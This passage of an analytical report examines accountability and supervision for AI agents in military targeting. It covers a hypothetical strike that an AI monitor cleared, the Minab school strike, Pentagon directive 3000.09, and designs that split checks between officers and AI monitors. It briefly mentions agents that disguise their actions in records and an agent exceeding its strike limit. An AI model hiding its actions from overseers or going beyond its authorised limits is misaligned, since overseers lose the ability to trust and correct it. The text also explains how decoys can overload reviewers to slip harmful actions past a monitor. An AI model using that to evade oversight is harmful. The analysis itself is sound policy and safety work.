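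The certifier approved the monitor because it caught 90% of harmful proposals in her tests. But the tests gave it complete records, and in the field it received only a summary. If she knew about this difference, or should have asked, she shares the blame. Some armed forces, including those of the United States, can punish people for negligently failing to do their duty. It would be harder to prove that her failure caused nine deaths, because the monitor might have missed the error even with complete records.

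If the developer knew that its orchestrator sometimes drops important information when it creates an agent, and kept quiet about it, the developer deserves much of the blame. Suing it could still be difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims about design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not. The sub-agent's instruction was not in any specification, and it is unclear how a court would treat a harmful instruction that software wrote during a battle.

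The state's position is simpler. Its army fired the guns, so it has to answer for the strike, whoever or whatever wrote the instruction. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the hospital's request was already on the army's network. The victims' government could seek compensation on this basis without proving that any individual committed a crime, although it might not find a court with the power to hear the claim.

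Perhaps none of the people involved was careless. The commander relied on the certificate, the certifier relied on the developer's description of the system, and the developer disclosed the weakness in a manual given to a different office. This would be a responsibility gap, but it would exist because nobody had the job of testing what happens when an orchestrator creates an agent, not because the sub-agent was too autonomous for anyone to predict. The army could have closed the gap by giving someone that job and the power to delay deployment.

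Requiring an officer's approval would have given investigators another person to hold responsible, but it would not have saved the people in the ambulances if the officer had seen only the same summary.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

An army could make commanders answer for everything their agents do. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that officers should command agents as subordinates rather than use them as tools, and that humans should own all the risk. He draws partly on a hobby project in which he runs dozens of agents to look for cheap AI hardware.

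When commanders delegate authority to people, those people become answerable for how they use it. Nichols argues that commanders can also delegate tasks down a chain of AI agents, but can't make the agents answerable for them. A commander can retrain, dismiss or punish a person who fails. A commander can withdraw an agent that fails, but the agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind. Its share of responsibility therefore returns to the commander, even if another agent gave it the task. Nichols wants to ensure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

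Command responsibility would not apply even if agents were called subordinates, because agents cannot commit crimes. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, but agents may lack this safeguard. Nichols removes the refusals that developers train into his models, and he argues that the military could do the same while training models on the law of war and having officials validate them before use. If that training failed, an agent might carry out an order that a soldier would have refused.

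Someone who owns a risk is accountable for it only if they have a way to assess it. Nichols partly accepts this, since he wants commanders to judge agents on specific mission tasks rather than on general ability. He cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. A commander who trusted it with the short task because it had done well on the long one would have been wrong.

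Navies often remove a captain whose ship runs aground, even if he was asleep at the time. This strict responsibility gives captains a strong reason to be careful, and it can be fair because they train their crews and decide who is on watch. A commander of agents has comparable control only if he can see their test results, restrict their tasks and refuse to use them. If headquarters makes him use a model that changed last week, and he hasn't seen any tests of the new version, blaming him for its mistakes makes him a moral crumple zone too. The officials who ordered him to use it should answer for that risk, whatever he signed.

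Nichols proposes a trial that would give commanders some of this control. About six officers would each run a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten humans, including a lawyer and a technical officer who certifies the agents. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They could train their own models, but each retrained model would have to pass validation again.

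Hepworth and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, "meaningful human command", as an alternative to meaningful human control. They use "control" to mean that a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. Under meaningful human command, the commander instead sets the purpose and limits of a mission, and the machine decides how to carry it out and can delegate parts of its task to other machines. Accountability rests with the military unit as a whole, under existing doctrine and rules, rather than depending on one person's ability to intervene.

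Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional vehicle that drives an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to notify him, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the detour while the vehicle is already on the way. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

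This is easy to agree with because the soldier reaches the surgeons. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could have argued that he never approved the route, and the vehicle's designers could have argued that the commander had ordered the vehicle to save the soldier's life. Making the whole unit accountable would not settle which of them was right.

The same ambiguity would be more dangerous in an armed agent. At the river, an agent with a limit of six strikes might lose contact with the commander and fire a seventh time because it judged that his purpose required it. The limit would then no longer show what he had authorised. Orders therefore need to specify which limits an agent may exceed when it loses contact, and these should not include limits on killing people.

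### What the Minab inquiry needs to establish

The strike on the school in Minab shows how hard it can be to trace a decision even when people, not AI supervisors, check the targets. It took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in it anonymously described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

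There is no final count of the dead. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Kurdistan24's *In the Rubble of an Iranian School, a Father's Grief* reports 120 dead students, along with teachers and bystanders, and three missiles rather than two. Știrile ProTV's *Anchetă în SUA după atacul asupra unei școli de fete din Iran* reports that Iran's ambassador in Geneva gave an early toll of 150 schoolgirls, which Reuters could not confirm.

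Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168, and that a UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, including 22 in Lamerd. That would leave at least 156 in Minab. The US military denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

The officials' account begins years before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017, the school appears to have been walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

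Before the war, this listing went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the error.

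According to the officials, some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The findings so far show that people over-relied on Maven, but not that Maven misidentified the school, since the site already had the wrong label when it entered the system. Super Express' *Amerykańska rakieta uderzyła w szkołę dla dziewcząt?* cites a Washington Post report that the Pentagon chose targets using a version of Maven that ran on the AI model Claude. It adds that nobody knew whether this technology played a part in the Minab strike.

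After the strike, Palantir added a monitoring function to Maven that re-checks intelligence and flags inconsistencies. Staff now have a better reason to expect warnings, so the Pentagon needs someone to measure how many errors the function misses. Otherwise, the same misunderstanding could happen again.

The UN mission judged the strike more harshly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by acting recklessly while "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian building, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The US government rejects the findings. The quoted finding concerns the United States as a whole, whereas a criminal conviction would require proof of what particular people knew. Someone who saw only the Revolutionary Guard label might not have known of the risk, but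 a person who had read the 2019 note and approved the target would have.

Records could resolve two discrepancies in the public accounts. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But images from 2019 should have shown changes that were visible by 2018. The accounts also give different reasons for the strike. The Pentagon officials describe an outdated listing, while the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both could be true, but the UN finding would mean that someone had considered the site more recently.

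To trace the decision, investigators need at least:

- the target file that each reviewer saw, with the date and source of every image
- the reason the site was on the list, and who or what recommended it for the first day
- the name of each reviewer, what that person checked and how long it took
- any warnings in other systems, and who could read them
- what Palantir promised that Maven would check, and what staff believed it would check
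- who decided to cut the civilian-harm teams and leave them out of the planning

Investigators can also question the people involved, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that they have interviewed service members. They could ask an agent why it proposed a target, but its answer might be plausible without being a true account of how it decided, so they would need records from the time of the strike. Nichols would have every unit keep records of model versions, mission orders, the tasks agents receive and any human interventions. To trace the river strike, investigators would also need whatever the monitor read before it let the strike through, because its verdict alone would not show that it never received the hospital's request.

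Investigators who had the exact model and inputs could run the same decision many times, which they cannot do with an officer. If the monitor approved the strike in 90 of 100 runs, the army would have a serious defect to fix. If it approved the strike in only two, the approval was probably a rare failure. Investigators could then add the hospital's request and see whether the monitor blocked the strike. They would still need other evidence, because agents can disguise their actions in the records, as some of OpenAI's did.

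None of this helps the public if the government keeps the results secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months by mid-October 2026, but senior officials wanted to delay its release until after the elections. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give its report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days would not yet have begun.

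## What current rules require of each arrangement

Before the agents at the river go into service, an army lawyer would have to decide whether the guns may fire on a monitor's clearance alone. For American forces the answer is probably yes, as long as senior officials have approved the system and a commander has decided where, when and why to use it. The rules differ in legal force. Treaties and statutes are binding. Most of the detailed rules on autonomy are in the Pentagon's own policy, which it can rewrite or waive, and many of the strictest demands are in proposals that states have not adopted.

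### The law of war

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing humanitarian law applies to them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Attackers must comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality and take feasible precautions, whatever software they use.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. At the river, the commander who set the limits in the afternoon planned the attack, so the duty falls on him even though he did not know which vehicles the guns would hit.

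He can meet that duty without approving each strike, depending on what is feasible. If an officer is on duty and has four minutes, her check is feasible, and the army would need a good reason to leave it out. The check is not feasible when six missiles are approaching a ship. The same test applies to the information the army gives the monitor, such as the hospital's transport requests. This reading extends general wording to a new case, and a court might be more lenient.

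Proportionality also limits how far ahead the commander can decide, because military advantage and the risk to civilians change during a battle. The law sets no fixed time limit, but the longer the guns operate on the decision he made that afternoon, the harder it is for him to claim that he weighed the harm to civilians.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

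The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this judgement is about how, when, where and why people use a weapon. Nobody has to control the weapon manually, so a human in the loop isn't required, though many people think it is. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A commander who studies the agents' test results, chooses the bend and allows six strikes before dawn has arguably exercised judgement in this sense.

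The directive is flexible for a sensible reason, since a rule that a person must approve every shot would forbid a ship's crew to switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. But it sets no minimum level of human judgement, so the lawyer can't look up how much is enough.

Its definitions are more exact. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a monitor's clearance does not count as an operator's intervention. If the guns and their agents together count as a weapon system, the arrangements at the river fall into these categories:

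| At the river | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The guns fire unless she cancels | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| A monitor clears strikes, and the commander can halt them in time | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| A monitor clears strikes, and the commander learns of them from the log | Autonomous | Yes |

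In a semi-autonomous system (the first row), software may find, track and identify potential targets, show them to an operator, rank the ones she selects and time the shot, as long as she keeps control of the decision to select. An operator who accepts every proposal in two seconds still formally keeps that control, and her system needs no senior review. The Congressional Research Service's summary implies that the review covers semi-autonomous weapons too, but the directive exempts them unless they also have an autonomous mode.

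Senior officials look less closely at the arrangement that depends on a human checker's attention, although people in experiments miss a large share of agents' errors. The checker's system still has to pass ordinary testing and a legal review, and its screen must help trained operators make informed decisions. The directive doesn't require anyone to measure how often the checker misses errors or to give her a minimum time to decide.

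### Two rounds of approval

For an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the process is as follows:

1. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design. They verify that it allows for human judgement, keeps engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.
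2. Before fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research, and the three look at evidence. They need results from realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures, trained operators who can switch the system off, a completed legal review, and a plan for noticing when the environment or the data change.
3. A modified system goes through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that the officials approved.
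4. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

Weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review if they engage only objects, such as missiles, and an operator supervises them. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend deployed drones. The guns at the river would probably not qualify, because they are firing at a crossing some distance away and there are people in the vehicles.

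The process suits a missile launcher better than a group of agents. After a change, testers may have to examine each new "operating state" and how the system moves from one state to another. An engineer can list a launcher's states, such as standby, tracking and firing, but nobody can write a useful list for an agent that makes its own plan. An army that replaces its agents' model every few months would also have to decide each time whether the new model differs "substantially" from the old one, and the directive gives no measure for that.

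Even when its communications are jammed, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intends must either break off or get further input from an operator. A monitor is not an operator, so its permission would not be enough. If the commander had allowed an agent to fire six times, and it lost contact and fired a seventh, it would breach the directive even if the seventh target was real.

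### Systems outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities. The Army could therefore buy the self-deleting agent it wants for enemy networks without the senior review, even if operators could see or stop very little of what the agent did. The law of war would still apply to its use in an armed conflict. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

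For AI agents, the directive's most important exclusion may be the one for systems that are not weapons. The Pentagon can describe an agent that only recommends targets as decision support, which would exempt Agent Network from the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is part of what makes a weapon autonomous, and that the Pentagon should add it to its definition. A lawyer could argue that the current wording already covers software connected to a weapon, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts related equipment as part of a weapon system. That argument is weaker for software that only displays a list of targets on an officer's screen.

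The directive applies the Pentagon's AI principles to a weapon's AI and requires tests of whether that AI is robust, but it leaves the test methods to other guidance. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes a little too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any change that AI makes to safety-critical or security-critical code. If an agent rewrote the program that enforces the 500-metre limit around the hospital, a person would presumably have to approve the new version, but no equivalent rule requires a person to approve the strike.

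### The replacement ordered in June

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and calls for a review every year after that. No updated version appeared to be public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. A 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some members may know more than the public does.

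The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the new version will require. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that respects the chain of command. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an orchestrator could pass on a commander's order but not hold a commander's authority. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed. The definition doesn't specify who does the monitoring, so an AI that watches agents and blocks some strikes could plausibly meet it.

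The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The update may still keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the order to respect the chain of command could support doing so. Officials could also make the phrase stricter without violating the memorandum. Until the update is published, outsiders can check a system only against the 2023 version.

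### A human "always in the loop"

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV, the Pentagon expects a move from today's human-in-the-loop systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the same new chapter, on the future of targeting, it says that fast warfare and enemy AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

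The doctrine uses "human in the loop" for systems in which a human initiates actions, though the term more commonly means that a human approves them. The officer at the river is hard to place under the doctrine's definition, because the agents start the process and she gives approval at the end. "Human monitoring" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an officer can cancel each strike, or that an officer watches general performance while a monitor clears the strikes.

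However, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply those guidelines. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon, so an autonomous system would still have to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09.

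When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also extended to all of the department's AI the assurance that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well be how American forces use AI today, and it is compatible with the doctrine, which concerns the future. But it is a much firmer commitment than either the doctrine or the directive contains.

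The official also did not define "critical". If it covers every lethal strike, an officer must approve each strike by the guns at the river. If it covers only the decision to open fire that night, the commander has already given the required approval. In either case, a lawyer could not rely on a press statement, and a future secretary could drop the practice without changing a rule.

### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

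Congress has mostly passed laws that require the Pentagon to report to it. Besides giving the 30-day notice of changes to the directive, the Pentagon must report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons and notify Congress of any waiver of the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service. These laws are binding, which makes it harder for the Pentagon to loosen its policy without Congress knowing, but they do not forbid a strike that only an AI has checked. The Congressional Research Service says US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and it leaves Congress to consider whether to restrict their use without human involvement.

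The annual defence bill for 2027 could also reorganise the forces that would use such weapons. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's version would create a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The provision was only in the Senate's version, so the final bill may leave it out.

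The Pentagon has a similar plan. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, that would build and supply drones and robots for all the services. Its planners want to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

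Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve a new command of this kind. Vincent reports that a statute must authorise it. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander and the special buying powers might need legislation. According to the planners' memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

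The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and at scale. Vincent's account of the memo includes deadlines for career fields, buying powers and the commander's nomination, but none for rules on supervision. The command would still be subject to Directive 3000.09, but its creation could strain the review, because officials who now see a few autonomous weapons might have to judge many. The Army alone has ordered its staff to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and rocket systems, combat vehicles and several other types by fiscal year 2028.

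The Senate's version might make one command responsible for both expanding the use of these systems and testing them. That command would then have a reason to report good results, so the three officials who approve fielding would need test evidence from somebody else.

### Anthropic's contract terms

For a time, Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's AI suppliers, imposed a stricter rule than the Pentagon did. Its terms barred using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Under these terms, Claude could presumably help prepare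 a proposal for the officer at the river, but it could not run guns that fire on a monitor's clearance.

In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

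The Pentagon was concerned about who could interrupt a mission. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the department feared people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. NSPM-11 has since made this concern general policy by requiring contracts or other measures that prevent any company from disabling an AI system that forces depend on.

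Critics reply that a company can refuse to supply a product for a dangerous use without being a security risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports on a brief in which 17 former officials argued that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warned that developers will hesitate to set safeguards if the Pentagon can exclude them for any safeguard it dislikes.

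The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two different statutes. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic under one of them and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion under the other by two votes to one. The majority held that this statute did not require the supplier to have a bad motive, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

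Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

These cases concern procurement law and free speech, so they don't settle whether a person must approve a strike, but they affect which rules decide that question. A contract that allows any lawful use is no stricter than the law. If suppliers accept such contracts, the limits on AI supervision depend on the law of war and on a directive that the Pentagon can change.

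### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The draft text calling for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" comes from these talks. "Context-appropriate" is as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate." "Control" probably requires more, since a commander who can't limit or stop the weapons does not control them in any ordinary sense. An AI-supervised system with a working halt button might meet this standard, but a drone that keeps choosing targets after it loses its link would be less likely to.

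Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker outcome, which gives the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

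The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The ban on targeting people might not cover the guns at the river, because their agents look for vehicles. The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover them if nobody can predict what the agents will treat as a bridging truck. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross also asked for human supervision with the ability to intervene in time, which an officer on the loop could provide but AI supervision alone would not.

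China supports a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 paper to the talks, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the paper's wording suggests, a halt button would exempt the AI-supervised guns from the ban.

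Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new binding treaty. In December 2024 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, joined only by Belarus and North Korea. It accepts that people should control such weapons but wants each state to choose how, and it doesn't regard direct control as the only option. On that view, Russia could decide that limits set in advance and enforced by software count as human control.

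Britain's wording is closer to the draft text. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes British policy as seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Involvement can come before a strike as well as during it, so the commander's limits for the afternoon might count. But a British lawyer would find it harder than a Russian one to defend agents whose choices the commander could not explain or foresee. The wording is policy, so it binds British forces only while the government keeps it.

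In October 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a binding protocol. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for cluster munitions. It would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, which does not currently support a ban, probably would not.

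## Dividing decisions between people and AI supervisors

Current rules allow commanders to assign some checks to people and others to AI supervisors. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that the choice should depend on the function. They would give software more freedom to gather intelligence and classify sensor data, but require immediate human approval to designate or engage a target. A single policy for a whole force would either make officers spend their time checking drone routes or let an AI supervisor approve strikes.

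### Four tests

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list 11 features of a task that affect how to delegate it. Reversibility, verifiability and criticality matter most for armed agents, and combat adds the time available. This gives a commander four tests:

- Can the action be undone? A drone can turn back and a shell cannot.
- How much time is there? The relevant figure is the time left when a proposal reaches the checker, compared with how long a proper check takes.
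- Can a rule establish whether the action is correct? The rule also needs accurate data, such as the hospital's present position.
- How grave is an error? Failing to act can be an error too, as when a ship lets a missile through.

The time available determines whether a person can check an action, and the rule test determines how far to trust a machine's check. The gravity and permanence of a possible error determine how much checking the action needs. If an error would be grave and permanent, and neither a person nor a rule can catch it in time, both kinds of supervisor are inadequate. The army should then hold fire or keep agents out of that task, unless holding fire would be worse.

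| Decision | Can it be undone? | Time | Can a rule check it? | Gravity of an error | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply routing | Usually, until the convoy arrives | Minutes to hours | Mostly: loads, fuel, closed roads | Usually modest, but grave if it leads into an ambush | AI supervision, with a person for dangerous roads |
| Sensor tasking | The drone can return, but a missed moment is lost | Seconds to minutes | Partly: airspace and coverage, but not where to look | Low at first, higher if a strike relies on the pictures | AI supervision, with human audits |
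| Missile interception | No | Seconds | Partly: speed, path and identification signals | Grave whether the system fires wrongly or holds fire wrongly | Automatic fire at a narrow class of targets, with a crew on the loop |
| Target nomination | Yes, if someone looks again before the strike | Minutes to days | Poorly | Grave if a strike follows | Depends on the later approval |
| Planned strike | No | Hours to days | Only in part, such as distance from a hospital | Very grave | Human approval, plus machine checks that can only refuse |

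### The two hardest placements

Missile interception is hard to assign to either a person or an AI supervisor. It is grave and irreversible, which is a reason to give the decision to a person, but it leaves a person almost no time to decide. The case for automatic fire is strongest where holding fire would do the most harm. Suppose a track is either a missile that would kill 40 sailors or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. A commander who wants to save as many lives as possible, and whose interceptors always hit, should fire once the chance that the track is a missile exceeds about 5% (2 ÷ 42). Waiting for an officer to become confident would lose more lives on average.

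But if the aircraft might be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the threshold rises to 79% (150 ÷ 190). An officer who knows the flight schedule could then take a few seconds to check and save far more lives than the delay risks. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too.

Automatic fire by air defenses makes sense against something skimming the sea at nearly the speed of sound, because no airliner flies like that. If a crewed aircraft could also meet the criteria for firing, a person should decide whether to fire, even though this exposes the ship or battery to more risk. A person should also decide when to switch the automatic mode on.

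Target nomination looks safer to delegate, because adding a site to a list does not itself kill anyone and an officer can remove it later. Agents may also produce more candidates than staff can read, so officers' time might be better spent on the few that go forward. Human nomination does not prevent errors either. The school in Minab was already mislabelled when its listing entered Maven.

The same case also supports the opposite conclusion, because that listing survived for years after the site had changed. A nomination is reversible only if somebody looks at it again. Although an officer can remove a wrong candidate, she can't restore the 37 candidates that the agents never showed her.

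Whether a person or an AI should supervise target nomination therefore depends on the approval that comes later. If the approving officer has her own sources and several minutes, an AI can reasonably supervise nomination. If she approves in 20 seconds from the agents' summary, the nomination effectively decides the strike, and a person should check it. An army could also make nominations expire unless someone confirms them from recent evidence. That would create more work, but it might have shown that the label at Minab was out of date.

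### Combined designs and their weaknesses

A commander can use more than one method of supervision for a task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits for agents beforehand, plan with them, watch them work and review the results. An army could combine human and AI supervision in at least three ways.

The most obvious way to divide decisions is for a monitor to decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to an officer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the monitor sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent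 64% of actions.

Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way rather than measuring real ones, so the simulation doesn't establish that 64% is the right setting in practice. It does show how an enemy could exploit fatigue. When the monitor sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the monitor sent only 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Decoys could overload a targeting officer in the same way.

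Passing doubtful cases to a person improves accuracy only if the person judges them better than the machine. In a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental AI was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Sending its doubtful cases to a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered this to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. An army would need to estimate its officers' accuracy from audited decisions to know which result to expect.

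Cases may also have to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the human expert as a queue, so the penalty for passing on another case depends on how many are already waiting. If three cases were ahead of the ambulances and each took two minutes, the officer would reach the ambulances after six minutes, too late for the four-minute chance to strike. If the guns hold fire by default, the delay would save the ambulances, but it would also let real bridging trucks escape.

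This design's most serious weakness is that a monitor can be confident and wrong. Yan tested a classifier that sorts software tools into categories so that users can forbid a whole category. It let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Asking the user whenever the classifier was unsure reduced this only to 11%, because the classifier was confident in most of its mistakes. The agents at the river could be 94% sure that the ambulances were bridging trucks, so a monitor using the same pictures might never ask the officer. Such mistakes would also go undetected if the monitor learned only from the cases it passed to the officer.

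An officer who hears from the monitor only a few times a week may also have lost the skill and situation awareness she needs, as Mitchell and colleagues warn.

Human audits of random samples can catch the monitor's confident errors, because people also examine cases the monitor did not flag. But serious errors are rare, so a sample may contain few or none. If 0.5% of strikes are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no wrong strikes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

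Auditors can get better estimates by sampling more heavily where they expect failures, such as thermal images taken at night, and then weighting the results to match normal use. They also need evidence that was not available to the monitor. Even then, an audit comes too late for the first people harmed by an error. Audits therefore suit sensor tasking far better than strikes, because the army can correct later tasking decisions.

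In a third design, people approve a mission's limits instead of each act. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes building the commander's intent and constraints into the system rather than relying on occasional human intervention. This gives people time to think before the fighting starts, and the coded limits still apply when the communications link fails.

However, the commander has to anticipate the important cases. His 500-metre rule, for example, does not protect ambulances 900 metres from the hospital. People may also avoid setting firm rules. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules mostly chose "ask". They blocked fewer unwanted actions than the other groups but felt about as much in control, so a commander's confidence in his limits is poor evidence that they work.

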